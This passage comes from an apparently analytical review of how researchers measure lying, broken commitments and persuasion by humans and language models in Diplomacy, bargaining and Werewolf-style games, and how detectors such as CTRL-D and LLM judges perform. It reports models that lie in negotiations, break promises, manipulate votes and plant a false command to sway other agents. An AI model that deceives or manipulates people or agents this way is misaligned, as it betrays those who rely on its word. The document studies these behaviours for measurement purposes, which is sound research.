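All eight tactics correlated positively with gains in supply centres over the year. The correlation was highest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20), and lowest for personal thoughts (0.13). In a dataset of this size, these correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Even the highest accounts for less than 6% of the variation in gains.

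Li and colleagues also used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres, and their models were right about 61% of the time. They compare this with a baseline of 50%, but their precision and recall figures imply that players gained centres in about 46% of cases. Always predicting "no gain" would therefore be right 54% of the time, about seven percentage points less than the models.

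### Why the correlations don't show that talk causes gains

Suppose Germany has eight units and England has three. Germany has more moves to discuss and more neighbours who want its help, so it will probably write more messages of every kind. It is also more likely to capture territory that year. The number of messages and the gains would then be correlated even if nobody paid attention to what Germany wrote.

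Timing creates a similar problem. Li and colleagues added up a player's messages over a whole game year and compared them with the change in centres at the year's end. A year has two rounds of moves, so some of the messages come after the spring moves have already gone well. Players who have agreed on an attack also need to discuss the details. In both cases, a gain that is already likely leads to more messages. Attentive players may also write more and give better orders.

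How much players wrote matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues accounted for message length and the other tactics, discussing moves and building rapport were the only tactics that still had a clear positive link with gains. Apologies and compliments had almost no link with gains, and the other four tactics (giving reasons, reassurance, sharing information and personal thoughts) were now linked to smaller gains. This doesn't show that reassuring an ally is a mistake, because players may offer reassurance mostly when a position is going badly, and the effects of tactics that usually occur together are hard to separate.

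Li and colleagues also compared eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centres, which partly addresses the Germany problem. At five centres, winners averaged about 20 on their measure of message frequency and losers about 12.5. Winners were clearly more talkative at every level from four to eight centres, but the differences at three centres and at nine or more were not statistically reliable. So centre count alone can't explain why winners sent more messages. But five centres behind a friendly border are worth more than five between two enemies, and the winners may have been better players overall, including at writing orders.

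An experiment would give a clearer answer, and Li and colleagues came close to running one. They trained three language models on 18,420 messages from human players who were gaining centres, and the models' mix of tactics generally moved closer to the human one. But they didn't have the models play whole games before and after training. If the retrained models had captured more centres with the same skill at giving orders, that would have been much better evidence that these tactics work.

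### Similar deals, different rates of lying

A good result might seem a safer sign of skill at deceit in two-party bargaining, where there are no armies to move and the messages decide almost everything. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of bargaining with cases from a business-school course, such as a job offer or the sale of a property. Two negotiators with private preferences exchange messages over six rounds. Software then calculates from the final contract how much each gained compared with walking away.

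In one of the job-offer cases, Zhu and colleagues had two copies of the same model bargain with each other, and compared the joint value of their deals with that of deals between 23 pairs of business students. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all did significantly better than the students. But when they checked the transcripts for deception, Zhu and colleagues found a lie rate of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and rates in the single digits or low double digits for models from xAI, which makes Grok 4. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about 34% and 32%.

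Joint value rewards cooperation, so lying may matter more for how two parties divide the gains than for how large the gains are. But a payoff calculated from the contract doesn't show whether anyone lied, whether it measures the total gains or one party's share. If one candidate gets a higher salary by inventing a rival offer and another gets the same salary by describing a real one, their contracts and scores are identical.

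## How are lies and broken promises counted?

To count lies, researchers need something to compare a message with. In Diplomacy, they have used the speaker's own admission, the speaker's orders, a language model's reading of both, and an estimate of what each side stands to gain if an offer is false. These methods often give different results for the same messages, so a lying rate means little unless the reader knows which method the researchers used.

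### What players admit to

The standard set of labelled lies comes from *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020). In twelve games between people, senders marked whether each message contained a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed the message. The researchers told players that lying typically means saying something one knows to be false in order to deceive the listener. Senders marked 842 of 17,289 private messages (4.9%) as lies.

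Recipients were poor at spotting lies. Only a quarter of the messages they suspected were lies (a precision of 0.25), and they suspected only a fifth of all the lies (a recall of 0.20).

Senders know their own intent best, but they may not admit to every lie. *PU-Lie* (2025), a lie detector built on this dataset, therefore treats messages without a lie label as a mixture of lies and truths. Still, an admission can reveal lies that no other record would. In one message that its sender marked as a lie, Italy asks whether the two players are friends and says it has told the truth all game, a claim that no order on the board could contradict.

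It is harder to tell what the 842 lies were about. *Should I Trust You?* sorted them by keyword to get its figure of fewer than 1.7% for deceptive messages about moves. It counted any lie containing a word such as "move", "support" or "attack" as being about moves, which gave 286 messages. Of the remaining lies, it counted those with "trust" or "friend" as feigned trust and those with "sorry" or "busy" as false excuses, so "I am a bit new at this stuff, sorry" counts as a false excuse. More than half of the lies (459) fitted no category, but some of these may still be about moves, since a lie like "I'm going to Munich" contains none of the keywords.

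In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied messages between pairs of allied players in online games to find signs of betrayal that don't depend on anyone's admission. They found that lasting friendships had a certain balance in their language. A sudden change in the balance of positive sentiment, politeness or talk about future plans signalled a coming betrayal, even if the victim hadn't noticed. These cues can warn of betrayal but can't be used to count lies, because a player who turns less polite hasn't necessarily said anything false. They also come from human writing, and a chat model trained to be friendly to everyone may not show them.

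### Matching promises to orders

A log of messages and orders allows a different check, which works for people and machines alike. The idea of counting broken commitments comes from Kramár and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and Honesty in Artificial Intelligence Methods for the Board Game of Diplomacy*. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* turns it into a formula. If a player promises action *a*, and *A* is the set of that player's final orders, then

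BC(a, A) = 1 if a is not in A, and 0 if it is

In England's broken promise to France, *a* is the order to support the attack on Burgundy. England's final orders don't include it, so the score is 1.

Extracting *a* from ordinary English is the difficult part. Annotators translated 8,878 utterances from the games of Peskov and colleagues into abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation for who does what to whom. Half of the utterances contained no game action. Most of the others left out details, such as a unit's type or location, because both players could see the map. The researchers then trained a parser to do the same translation. Its output scored 66.6 out of 100 for similarity to the human version, compared with 22.8 for a parser without Diplomacy training.

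Software then compares the parsed promises with the orders. If a player answers a proposal with "Sure", that counts as a promise to do what the other player proposed. But the software looks back only one message, so it misses agreements that players reach over a longer conversation.

To check the detector, experts labelled 4,792 messages by hand and found 28 deceptive ones. The detector flagged 39 messages, including 20 of those 28, which gives a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71. Both figures are rough because there were so few cases. Standard 95% intervals are about 0.36 to 0.66 for precision and 0.53 to 0.85 for recall.

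The parser causes many of the false alarms. In one exchange, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed to do so if its unit was forced out of Serbia. The parser recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia. Italy did not make that move, so the detector reported a broken commitment.

### Three counts from the same games

The 24 games between people and Cicero allow a direct comparison of three measures, because the researchers recorded senders' labels, recipients' suspicions and broken commitments for the same messages. The table gives each count as a share of the messages sent in that direction. Cicero did not label its messages.

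| Sender and recipient | Messages | Marked as a lie by sender | Suspected by recipient | Broken commitment detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | – | 63 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | – | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.76%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | – | – | 77 (0.58%) |

Whether people seem less honest with a machine than with each other depends on how dishonesty is measured. People reported lying to Cicero far more often than to each other. The paper gives the rates as 3.7% and 0.6%, but it divides both counts by all the messages that people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still clear difference. The detector, however, found slightly fewer broken commitments to Cicero than to people, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

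Players' suspicions are a poor measure of lies or broken promises. People identified only five of the 45 lies that other people told them, and they would have caught about three by assigning their 162 suspicions at random. They also suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments per message, according to the detector. In the survey after the games, 17% of respondents agreed that the AI players communicated transparently, and 45% agreed that the human players did. The suspicions may therefore depend more on how strange Cicero's messages seemed than on how many were false.

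The researchers had experts label 1,611 messages that people had sent in four of the games. The senders had marked 75 of these as lies and the experts marked 16, but only three messages were marked by both. Some of this gap arises because senders and experts have different information. Players often lie about relationships, and those lies don't show up in the orders. Players also sometimes break promises that they had marked as true. In one case, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear and marked its answer as true, then moved into Burgundy.

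Players could also mark more kinds of messages as lies than in the earlier dataset, including hedging about an alliance and anything else they felt was deceptive. Neither list should be treated as the ground truth for judging the other.

Even the comparison between people and Cicero depends on whether broken commitments are counted per message or per game. Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per game as a human player, and much of any conversation contains no promises. Per player per game, the detector found about 1.4 broken commitments for people and 1.3 for Cicero. But players who write more also set off more false alarms, and in the experts' check the detector wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest messages. If its error rates are the same for people and Cicero, the corrected figures are about 1.4 for people and 0.7 for Cicero. People probably did break more commitments, but the size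 of the difference depends on an error rate estimated from 19 false alarms in a single check.

### Language models as judges

Duffy and colleagues used two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of a parser. One identified France's promises, and the other checked them against France's orders. The researchers analyzed eight games for each of four models.

The instructions define promises broadly, counting "Let's", "We should" and conditional offers as well as "I will" and "I won't". If there are several possible promises, the software selects the one to which GPT-4o assigns the highest confidence. A promise counts as kept only if the next set of orders doesn't break it, and even supporting someone else's attack can break it.

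On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The rates differ even more between types of promise.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

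Duffy and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the models understand how much a promise would restrict them. They think models readily promise neutrality because it is easy to keep, and break the promises that would limit their freedom most.

Clumsy play could produce the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by leaving its units where they are, which many of these models did too often anyway. Orders to support an ally are harder to write, and the judge would presumably count a botched order as a broken promise.

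Broken promises of neutrality are therefore better evidence of betrayal than broken promises of support. Kimi-K2 broke 29.9% of its neutrality promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 10.4%, so Kimi-K2 still looks much less reliable. Kimi-K2 also made more promises of joint attacks, which all four models often broke, but this explains little of the overall gap. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini but broken each type at its own rate, it would still have broken about 48% of them. With only eight games per model, these figures could change considerably if the experiment were repeated.

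There is little evidence that the judge is accurate. Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three temperature settings, which control how random its answers are. The runs agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5 (0 is chance level, as with Gwet's AC1). These figures imply about 68% agreement by chance. This is only moderate consistency for one model judging the same messages three times. It also doesn't show whether GPT-4o was right, because all three runs could make the same mistake. A comparison with human experts, like the one for the AMR detector, would be more useful.

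### Why 0.76% and 51% can't be compared

Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2% of its promises. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that Kimi-K2 is about 70 times as dishonest.

The biggest difference between counting methods is the denominator. Suppose a player sends 200 messages in a game, makes a promise in ten of them, and breaks four of those promises. The same behaviour gives a rate of 2% when measured per message and 40% when measured per promise.

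The methods also define a promise differently. The AMR detector needs a specific move to look up in the orders, so it would find nothing to check in "Let's work together against Austria". GPT-4o can count this as a promise, but then has to decide which orders would keep it. If the plan is for next year, GPT-4o may have no good way to decide, because it looks only at the next orders.

Checking a promise only against the next orders can also miss a betrayal. When Kimi-K2, playing France, pressed Italy to withdraw its armies in autumn 1906, it offered in return to move its own army from Piedmont to Tuscany. The army ended up there, and Kimi-K2's private diary later described it as well placed to threaten Italy. A check of the autumn 1906 orders could count the offer as kept, even though the move set up the French invasion of spring 1908.

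Finally, the AMR check covered people and a system with a strong planner, whereas the four chat models often struggled to write valid orders. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would have to run both on the same games, divide by the number of promises, and exclude promises that a player visibly tried to keep. Until then, each rate is useful only for comparing players within its own study.

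### Scoring the offer

Players usually lie about moves for a reason, and CTRL-D, the lie detector in *Should I Trust You?*, looks for that reason using Cicero's value function, which estimates how well a player will do after a given combination of moves. It can therefore flag a suspicious offer before anyone submits orders, while methods that match promises to orders have to wait until the turn is over.

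Suppose player *j* asks player *i* to make the moves â_i and promises to make the moves â_j in return. Player *i* would otherwise play a_i, and player *j* might break the promise and play a_j. Let u_i(x, y) be the estimated future reward for player *i* if *i* plays x and *j* plays y. CTRL-D then calculates three numbers:

Bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

Switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

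Edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

Bait is what the target gains by accepting the offer if the offer is honest. Switch is what the target loses by accepting if the speaker then breaks the promise. Edge is what the speaker gains when the target falls for the offer.

For example, France's safe plan is to defend Marseilles with its army in Spain, but England proposes that France attack Burgundy instead. The values in this table are invented.

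| France's move | England's move | Value to France | Value to England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks Burgundy | Supports France | 0.30 | not needed |
| Defends Marseilles | Offers support that France doesn't use | 0.22 | not needed |
| Attacks Burgundy | Attacks Marseilles | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Defends Marseilles | Attacks Marseilles | not needed | 0.18 |

The bait is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08, so the offer looks attractive to France. The switch is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so France would lose heavily if England broke its word. The edge is 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10, so England has a reason to want France to believe the offer. All three are positive, as expected of an offer that is too good to be true.

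The three numbers describe how tempting a betrayal would be, so they would be the same even if England meant to keep its promise. CTRL-D therefore combines them with a numerical summary of the message's wording, produced by BERT, an older language model. A small neural network then turns the result into a probability that the message is a lie.

The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from the games of Peskov and colleagues. The senders had marked 80 of these messages as lies. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall into one number.

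| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected parsing | 0.960 | 0.300 | 0.457 |
| CTRL-D on explicit proposals only | 0.868 | 0.413 | 0.560 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging directly | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing orders | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Earlier neural network by Peskov and colleagues | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
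| Human recipients | 0.252 | 0.203 | 0.225 |

CTRL-D flagged about 20 messages and was wrong about only one. In that message, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its promise.

Because CTRL-D is so cautious, it missed 61 of the 80 lies. The parser found no proposed moves to evaluate in 41 of the missed lies and got the moves wrong in the other 20. Correcting those 20 by hand caught only about five more lies, raising recall from 0.238 to 0.300. A method this selective may be useful for warning a player, but it would greatly understate how often an agent lies.

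Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the opposite problem. The researchers gave it the board, the message and the orders Cicero would have chosen for the sender. When they asked directly whether the sender was being deceptive, it flagged 45.5% of all messages. Its precision was 0.095, compared with 0.08 for flagging messages at random, since 8% of the test messages were lies. In another version of the test, Llama compared the promised orders with Cicero's predictions and flagged a message if at least as many orders conflicted as matched. It then flagged far fewer messages but caught almost no lies.

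GPT-4o may do much better than Llama because it is a stronger model and, in the promise tracker, is given the player's actual orders. But Llama's results show why a language model's verdicts need checking against human labels before being reported as a lying rate.

CTRL-D's advantage is also hard to explain because none of the baselines is the same neural network without the bait, switch and edge values. Some of the improvement over the older network could come from BERT representing the wording better. Testing a version trained on the text alone would show how much the three values add.

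A second test used a much larger collection of webDiplomacy games, which included both people and Cicero. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of its flags, compared with 28.2% for the version of Llama that compared orders. The drop from 95% in the first test may be partly because that test counted lies that senders had admitted. The webDiplomacy games had no lie labels, so reviewers checked whether the sender's final orders broke their commitments.

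Another problem with using CTRL-D on language models is that its switch and edge scores depend on Cicero's predictions of what a player might do instead of keeping a promise. These predictions may be reasonable for a competent human player, but they are likely to be worse for a model that leaves its units standing or gives orders that don't fit its own plan.

### Changes of mind, vague alliances and true statements

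*More Victories, Less Cooperation* counts even an honest change of mind as deception if the speaker keeps quiet about it. Suppose Germany sincerely agrees to move to Sweden, then notices a French threat and moves to Denmark without telling England. England may waste an order supporting a move that never comes, so the count is a sensible measure of harm to England but a poor one of Germany's dishonesty. Germany would have labeled its own message "true", and that label would not capture the later decision to stay silent.

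The paper doesn't report separate counts for these cases, but researchers could distinguish many of them with existing records. In the 24 games with Cicero, players entered their planned moves before each round of talks, but the broken-commitment formula uses only the message and the final orders. If Germany planned to attack Norway, promised to move to Sweden and then attacked Norway, it was probably lying. It probably changed its mind if it had planned the promised move to Sweden but then went to Denmark.

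Duffy and colleagues could do something similar with the private notes in which models record whether they intend to keep their agreements. The promise tracker doesn't use these notes, and they may not reflect everything that influences a model's behaviour. But if a model notes that it will break a promise and then makes it anyway, that is much stronger evidence of a lie than a missing order.

Lies in vague talk about alliances are harder to count. In one game, Turkey, played by Cicero, proposed an alliance, and a human Italy replied "Of course!", as long as Turkey didn't build too many fleets. Italy was deceiving Turkey but hadn't promised a specific move, so the detector had nothing to check. CTRL-D can't calculate bait, switch or edge for such a message either, so it can use only the wording. GPT-4o may count the message as a promise, but would then have to judge from one turn's orders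 whether Italy was being a good ally. Only Italy's own label could show whether the message was a lie, and that requires a player who can be trusted to give one.

Order matching also misses the lies that players tell after breaking a promise. A player who attacks an ally may apologise and falsely claim to have mistyped the order. The attack counts as one broken commitment, but the excuse is not counted because it contains no promise, even though it may persuade the ally to trust the player again.

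None of these counts include deception by true statements. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* notes that some top Diplomacy players deliberately deceive others without telling an outright lie. These players have no false statement to admit to, and researchers who check their orders have no broken promise to find.

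## How is influence over another player's choice measured?

To measure influence, researchers have to find out whether a message changed what its recipient did. This is harder than counting the speaker's lies and broken promises, because nobody can observe what the recipient would have done without the message.

### Orders before and after talking

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* approaches the problem through the plans that players recorded before each round of talks in the 24 games between people and Cicero. Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea. England suggests Sweden instead, and Germany's final orders send the fleet to Sweden. The researchers count this as a successful persuasion by England. If *a* is the suggested action, A_before the recipient's planned orders and A_final the recipient's final orders, then

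Per(A_before, a, A_final) = 1 if a is in A_final but not in A_before, and 0 otherwise

The parser that looks for promises also finds the suggestions. It does better here than with broken commitments, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. For every 100 persuasions it detects, about 81 are real, and it misses roughly 32 others. The false detections partly offset the misses, so the total count should be only slightly too low.

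About 8% of messages contained an attempt at persuasion, whether a person or Cicero wrote them. The table shows the share of these attempts that succeeded. Its last two columns are rough estimates, calculated by applying the 8% figure to the number of messages sent in each direction.

| Sender and recipient | Success rate | Attempts (estimate) | Successes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 182 | 38 |
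| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 557 | 61 |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 412 | 35 |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 1,066 | 75 |

The researchers conclude that people are more persuasive than Cicero, and per attempt they clearly were. But Cicero may have changed more orders per game, about 1.4 compared with 1.1 for each person on these estimates, because it sent nearly twice as many messages as a human player. The researchers state in a footnote that people made more attempts per game, which is hard to reconcile with Cicero sending far more messages and making attempts at the same rate.

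The success rate also depends on how often the recipient already plans to make the suggested move, because such suggestions seem to count as attempts but can never count as successes. Cicero's planner finds strong moves by itself, so a person who gives it good advice may often be recommending moves it has already planned. This could explain part of the low success rate for messages to Cicero.

The two kinds of plan were also made differently. Cicero's came from its planner, but people had to type theirs in before they had spoken to anyone that turn, and some may have entered the first reasonable orders that came to mind. If a player later changed orders chosen that way, the change shows little influence from other players.

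This measure misses some of the most important influence. In the first section's example, France lost a supply centre because of England's false promise, but the formula gives the promise a score of 0 because France already planned to attack Burgundy, and its orders would have been the same before and after the talks. The formula also misses slow persuasion. If England talks Germany into a new strategy in spring, that strategy is already part of the plan Germany enters in autumn.

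### Taking the message away

The formula can also give a player credit for a change it didn't cause. Germany may have spent the ten minutes studying the map and found the move to Sweden without help. Russia may have proposed the same move, in which case the formula credits both England and Russia with a success. The more players there are, the more often this will happen. The precision of 0.81 measures only whether the software correctly identifies suggestions and changed orders, not whether one led to the other.

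With AI players, researchers could correct for this by replaying the turn without the message. Take 100 suggestions that were not in the recipients' original plans, and suppose that the recipients adopt 11 of them. The researchers then delete each suggestion, run the same turn again, and find that the recipients make the suggested move in 6 of the 100 cases anyway. These numbers are invented, but the calculation would be the same with real ones:

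Effect = 11/100 − 6/100 = 5 percentage points

The uncorrected measure would give a success rate of 11%, more than twice the actual effect of 5 points. A hundred suggestions would be too few to establish that effect, however. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference goes from about −3 to 13 points. Detecting an effect of this size with 80% probability would take nearly 500 runs with the message and nearly 500 without it.

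Researchers would also have to decide whether to keep the later messages or have the players write new ones. If they delete England's suggestion but keep every later message, Germany may receive a note from France about a plan it has never heard of. If all the players write new messages, the result includes the suggestion's indirect effects, such as Germany consulting France about it. Keeping the later messages comes closer to measuring the effect of one message, but having the players write new ones probably gives a better measure of how much England's suggestion mattered in the game. The recipient may also find the silence left by a deleted message suspicious, so a harmless substitute might be a better comparison.

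No published Diplomacy study appears to have made this correction, but researchers have used the same comparison elsewhere. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studies groups of language models that discuss a question and may change their answers. It compares each version of a message from another model with a run in which there is no such message. It also separates the effect of the other model's answer from that of its reasoning:

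Reasoning share = effect of reasoning ÷ (effect of answer + effect of reasoning)

Reasoning accounted for most of the influence. This share is easy to interpret only if the two effects are additive, which they were for some models but not others. In Diplomacy, a similar test could separate the effect of a bare proposal ("move to Sweden") from that of the promise of support that comes with it.

Another way to reduce coincidences is to fix the goal in advance. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) does this in One Night Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles vote on who is the werewolf. It tests whether a Minion, who is on the werewolf's side, can steer the final votes away from the werewolf and towards a particular innocent player. Causing general confusion does not count. The chosen player might have looked guilty anyway,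 so a comparison run without the Minion's messages would be useful.

None of this works with human players, because they can't go through the same ten minutes twice. The closest substitute would be to withhold or delay randomly chosen messages and compare the orders that follow. Players would have to agree to this beforehand, and some would probably start to wonder which of their messages had arrived.

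### Winning over six hostile neighbours

In one experiment, Duffy and colleagues used replay for a different purpose, to compare methods of persuasion. Turkey had one negotiation phase, in spring 1920, to improve its relationships with six enemies. The prescribed methods were reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy and an appeal to fairness. In a sixth condition, Turkey could plant a false command in its messages.

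DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played Turkey and tried every method 20 times. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. An attempt succeeded if a power raised its rating of Turkey from "enemy" by any amount.

Lies and apologies worked much better than reason or appeals to empathy and fairness. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1-mini produced no significant change except with the planted command.

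The size of these effects is unclear because the paper's figures don't fit together. In the discussion, the success rate is 31% for the planted command and 11% for lies. But according to the caption of the results chart, the command succeeded about as often as the best persuasion method and moved the ratings more than twice as far. Both could be true if apologies worked nearly three times as often as lies, but the paper doesn't report this. The discussion may also have mislabeled how far the ratings moved as success rates, since the ratio of 31 to 11 is about 2.8, which would fit the caption. The mismatch is in both the 2025 version and the conference version, so it is safer to rely on the order of the methods than on either percentage.

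The weaker methods may be more effective than they look. According to the caption, their confidence intervals overlap zero. The chart uses Wilson intervals, a standard type for proportions, which reach zero only when a method never succeeds. But a method that fails in all 20 trials could still have a true success rate of up to 16%.

The experiment had no condition in which Turkey sent no messages, but the methods that failed partly make up for this. If Mistral-Small had often softened its ratings without good reason, appeals to fairness would have seemed to work too. Spontaneous changes were therefore probably rare, so comparing against a no-message condition would probably not have changed the results for lies and apologies much.

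A bigger problem is that the experiment measured ratings rather than choices. A power that upgrades Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" counts as a success even if it attacks Turkey on the same turn. Duffy and colleagues could have let the six powers write their orders after the talks and counted the attacks on Turkey.

The methods are named for what the researchers asked the models to do, which may differ from what the models wrote. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a false claim in 57% of conversations where they had told one model to persuade another without making things up. Some of Turkey's reasoned arguments may also have contained lies, and it is hard to say what makes an apology sincere when a prompt demands it.

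### Skill or gullibility?

Duffy and colleagues' experiment can distinguish between persuaders, at least against this opponent. All three persuaders faced the same Mistral-Small in the same position, so GPT-4.1-mini's poor results must come from what it wrote. But the ranking of methods depends on the target as much as on the persuader. Mistral-Small may be unusually forgiving, or too weak a player to follow a reasoned argument about the board. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that other models may respond differently.

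To separate skill from gullibility, researchers need to pair several persuaders with several targets and test every combination. The success rate of persuader *p* with target *t* can then be split into four parts:

Success(p, t) = overall average + skill of p + gullibility of t + effect of this particular pairing

The games between people and Cicero happen to have this design, with two kinds of persuader and two kinds of target. When the target was a person, people's success rate was 10.2 points higher than Cicero's (21.1% against 10.9%). The gap was only 1.6 points when the target was Cicero (8.6% against 7.0%), so a researcher who had tested both persuaders only on Cicero would have found them almost equally good. On average, the choice of target changed the success rate by 8.2 points, compared with 5.9 for the choice of persuader.

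Even these numbers don't isolate the quality of the messages, because people may have discounted Cicero's suggestions once they recognised it as a machine. Language models also react to who seems to be speaking. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, presenting a text to a model as the model's own work changed the text's influence much more than moving it to a different place in the conversation.

Smith and colleagues paired each of six persuader models with each of three target models in a simpler setting, a two-agent negotiation over a meeting time. Telling a model to persuade lowered its average result in five of the six pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, and raised it in seven of the twelve pairings with the other two targets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to offer a compromise, which the persuaders turned down, so many of these negotiations ended without a meeting. When the target was more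 compliant, the same refusal to compromise got the persuaders their preferred time.

Measuring influence takes more care in games with three or more parties, because the other players also talk to the target. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use at least part of a crossed design in these games.

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) varies only the model being influenced. It shows different models the same records of Werewolf games and measures their suspicions before and after one player accuses another, so any difference between the results must come from the models themselves. Larger models were better at working out the hidden roles, but they still tended to accept accusations, especially from a player they trusted, even if that player was on the wolves' side.

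A debate task in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) keeps the truthful debater the same and varies the manipulator, so that changes in the juror's beliefs reflect the manipulator's ability. In the paper's bargaining task, each model negotiates with a copy of itself. This setup is reasonable for counting how often a model misstates its own valuation by more than 10%, but it would be a poor test of influence, because a model that is good at both lying and detecting lies could get the same result as one that is bad at both.

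The start-up Foaster.ai comes closer to a full cross in its Werewolf benchmark, *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* (2025). Every pair of the seven models played ten matches. Each model then received one Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses against rated opponents) for playing wolves, who must mislead the others, and another for playing villagers, who must see through them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two ratings were far apart, at 1360 as a villager and 1163 as a wolf.

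According to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-5 manipulated successfully 93% of the time as a wolf on both the first and second day of the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 60% to 44%, and Kimi-K2's from 53% to 30%. If success means that the village votes out an innocent player, these rates should be compared with chance, since innocent players are usually in the majority. An Elo rating assumes that a wolf has the same advantage over every village with a given rating. Testing whether some wolves are good only against certain villagers would require results for each pair, and ten matches per pair are too few.

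*Who's the Impostor?* (Fu, 2025) has far more data, with 90,720 four-player games across nine models and five modes of play. In each game, three players know the same secret word and the fourth, the impostor, has a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. The total equals six games in each mode for every possible way of seating four different models, which suggests that the study ran every combination. A player's centrality in the network of votes was the best predictor of its influence, with a correlation of about 0.87 with a measure of how efficiently it formed coalitions. But both measures seem to come from voting patterns, and a player can become central by following the majority as well as by leading it.

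A crossed version of Duffy and colleagues' experiment, with three persuaders, six methods, six target models and 20 trials of each combination, would take 2,160 runs. At the quoted price of less than $10 for 120 runs, this would cost under $180, though large models would be more expensive. Each target model should play all six hostile powers in its own set of runs. If the six models shared a board, they would discuss Turkey's messages with one another, and one gullible power could win over the rest.

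### From influence to manipulation

Suppose England honestly advises Germany to take Sweden, supports the move as promised, and Germany gains a supply centre. Under the formula, this counts as a success just as luring Germany into a trap would. *Among Them* (2025), which tests persuasion in its own game, points out that the measure doesn't identify the techniques players used.

To count a changed order as manipulation, researchers need further evidence, which could be a false statement, a concealed fact or a loss to the target.

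Falsity is the easiest property to add to a measure of influence. A researcher could count the cases in which the recipient adopts a suggestion and the sender breaks the promise that came with it. In the games with Cicero, people also marked their own lies, so the researchers could check how often a message marked as a lie changed the recipient's orders. They report persuasion and deception separately, but they could count the two together without running new games.

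The lie may still be irrelevant. England may falsely claim that France is about to attack while also giving Germany a good reason to move. Replay could test this with a third version of the message that leaves out only the false claim. In the invented example, suppose recipients adopt 11 of 100 suggestions after the full message, 8 without the false claim and 6 without any message. The message then raises adoption by 5 percentage points, 3 of which depend on the lie.

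Measuring concealment requires a record of what the sender knew or planned, and the orders that players enter before the talks provide part of it. If England advises Germany to leave Denmark without saying that it already plans to attack there, it is withholding a fact relevant to Germany's decision. But all Diplomacy players keep some plans to themselves, so counting every undisclosed plan would label almost all of them manipulators. A hidden fact should count only if it would have changed the recipient's choice, which researchers could check by revealing it in a replay.

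Loss to the target could be calculated with a value function like the one in CTRL-D. With the other players' final orders held fixed, the loss is

Loss = value of the recipient's original plan − value of the orders it finally gave

A positive number means that the recipient would have done better to ignore the advice. No one seems to have published this calculation for persuasion in Diplomacy. It would depend on the quality of the value function and would need to be used with other measures, because honest advice sometimes turns out badly and a deceived player sometimes benefits. Loss is therefore better evidence of harm than of manipulation. An order changed because of a false claim or a concealed fact fits the definition of manipulation even when the change happens to help the target.

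## Can agenda control be measured?

A chair can change what a group decides without persuading anybody, by choosing what the group votes on and in what order. According to *Propose or Vote* (2025), a paper on democratic procedures, the result depends heavily on both. Agenda control should be easier to isolate than persuasion because it is a formal right. Researchers can give the right to one agent, take it away and compare the results.

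### Three voters and a cycle

Suppose that three voters have to choose between A, B and C.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

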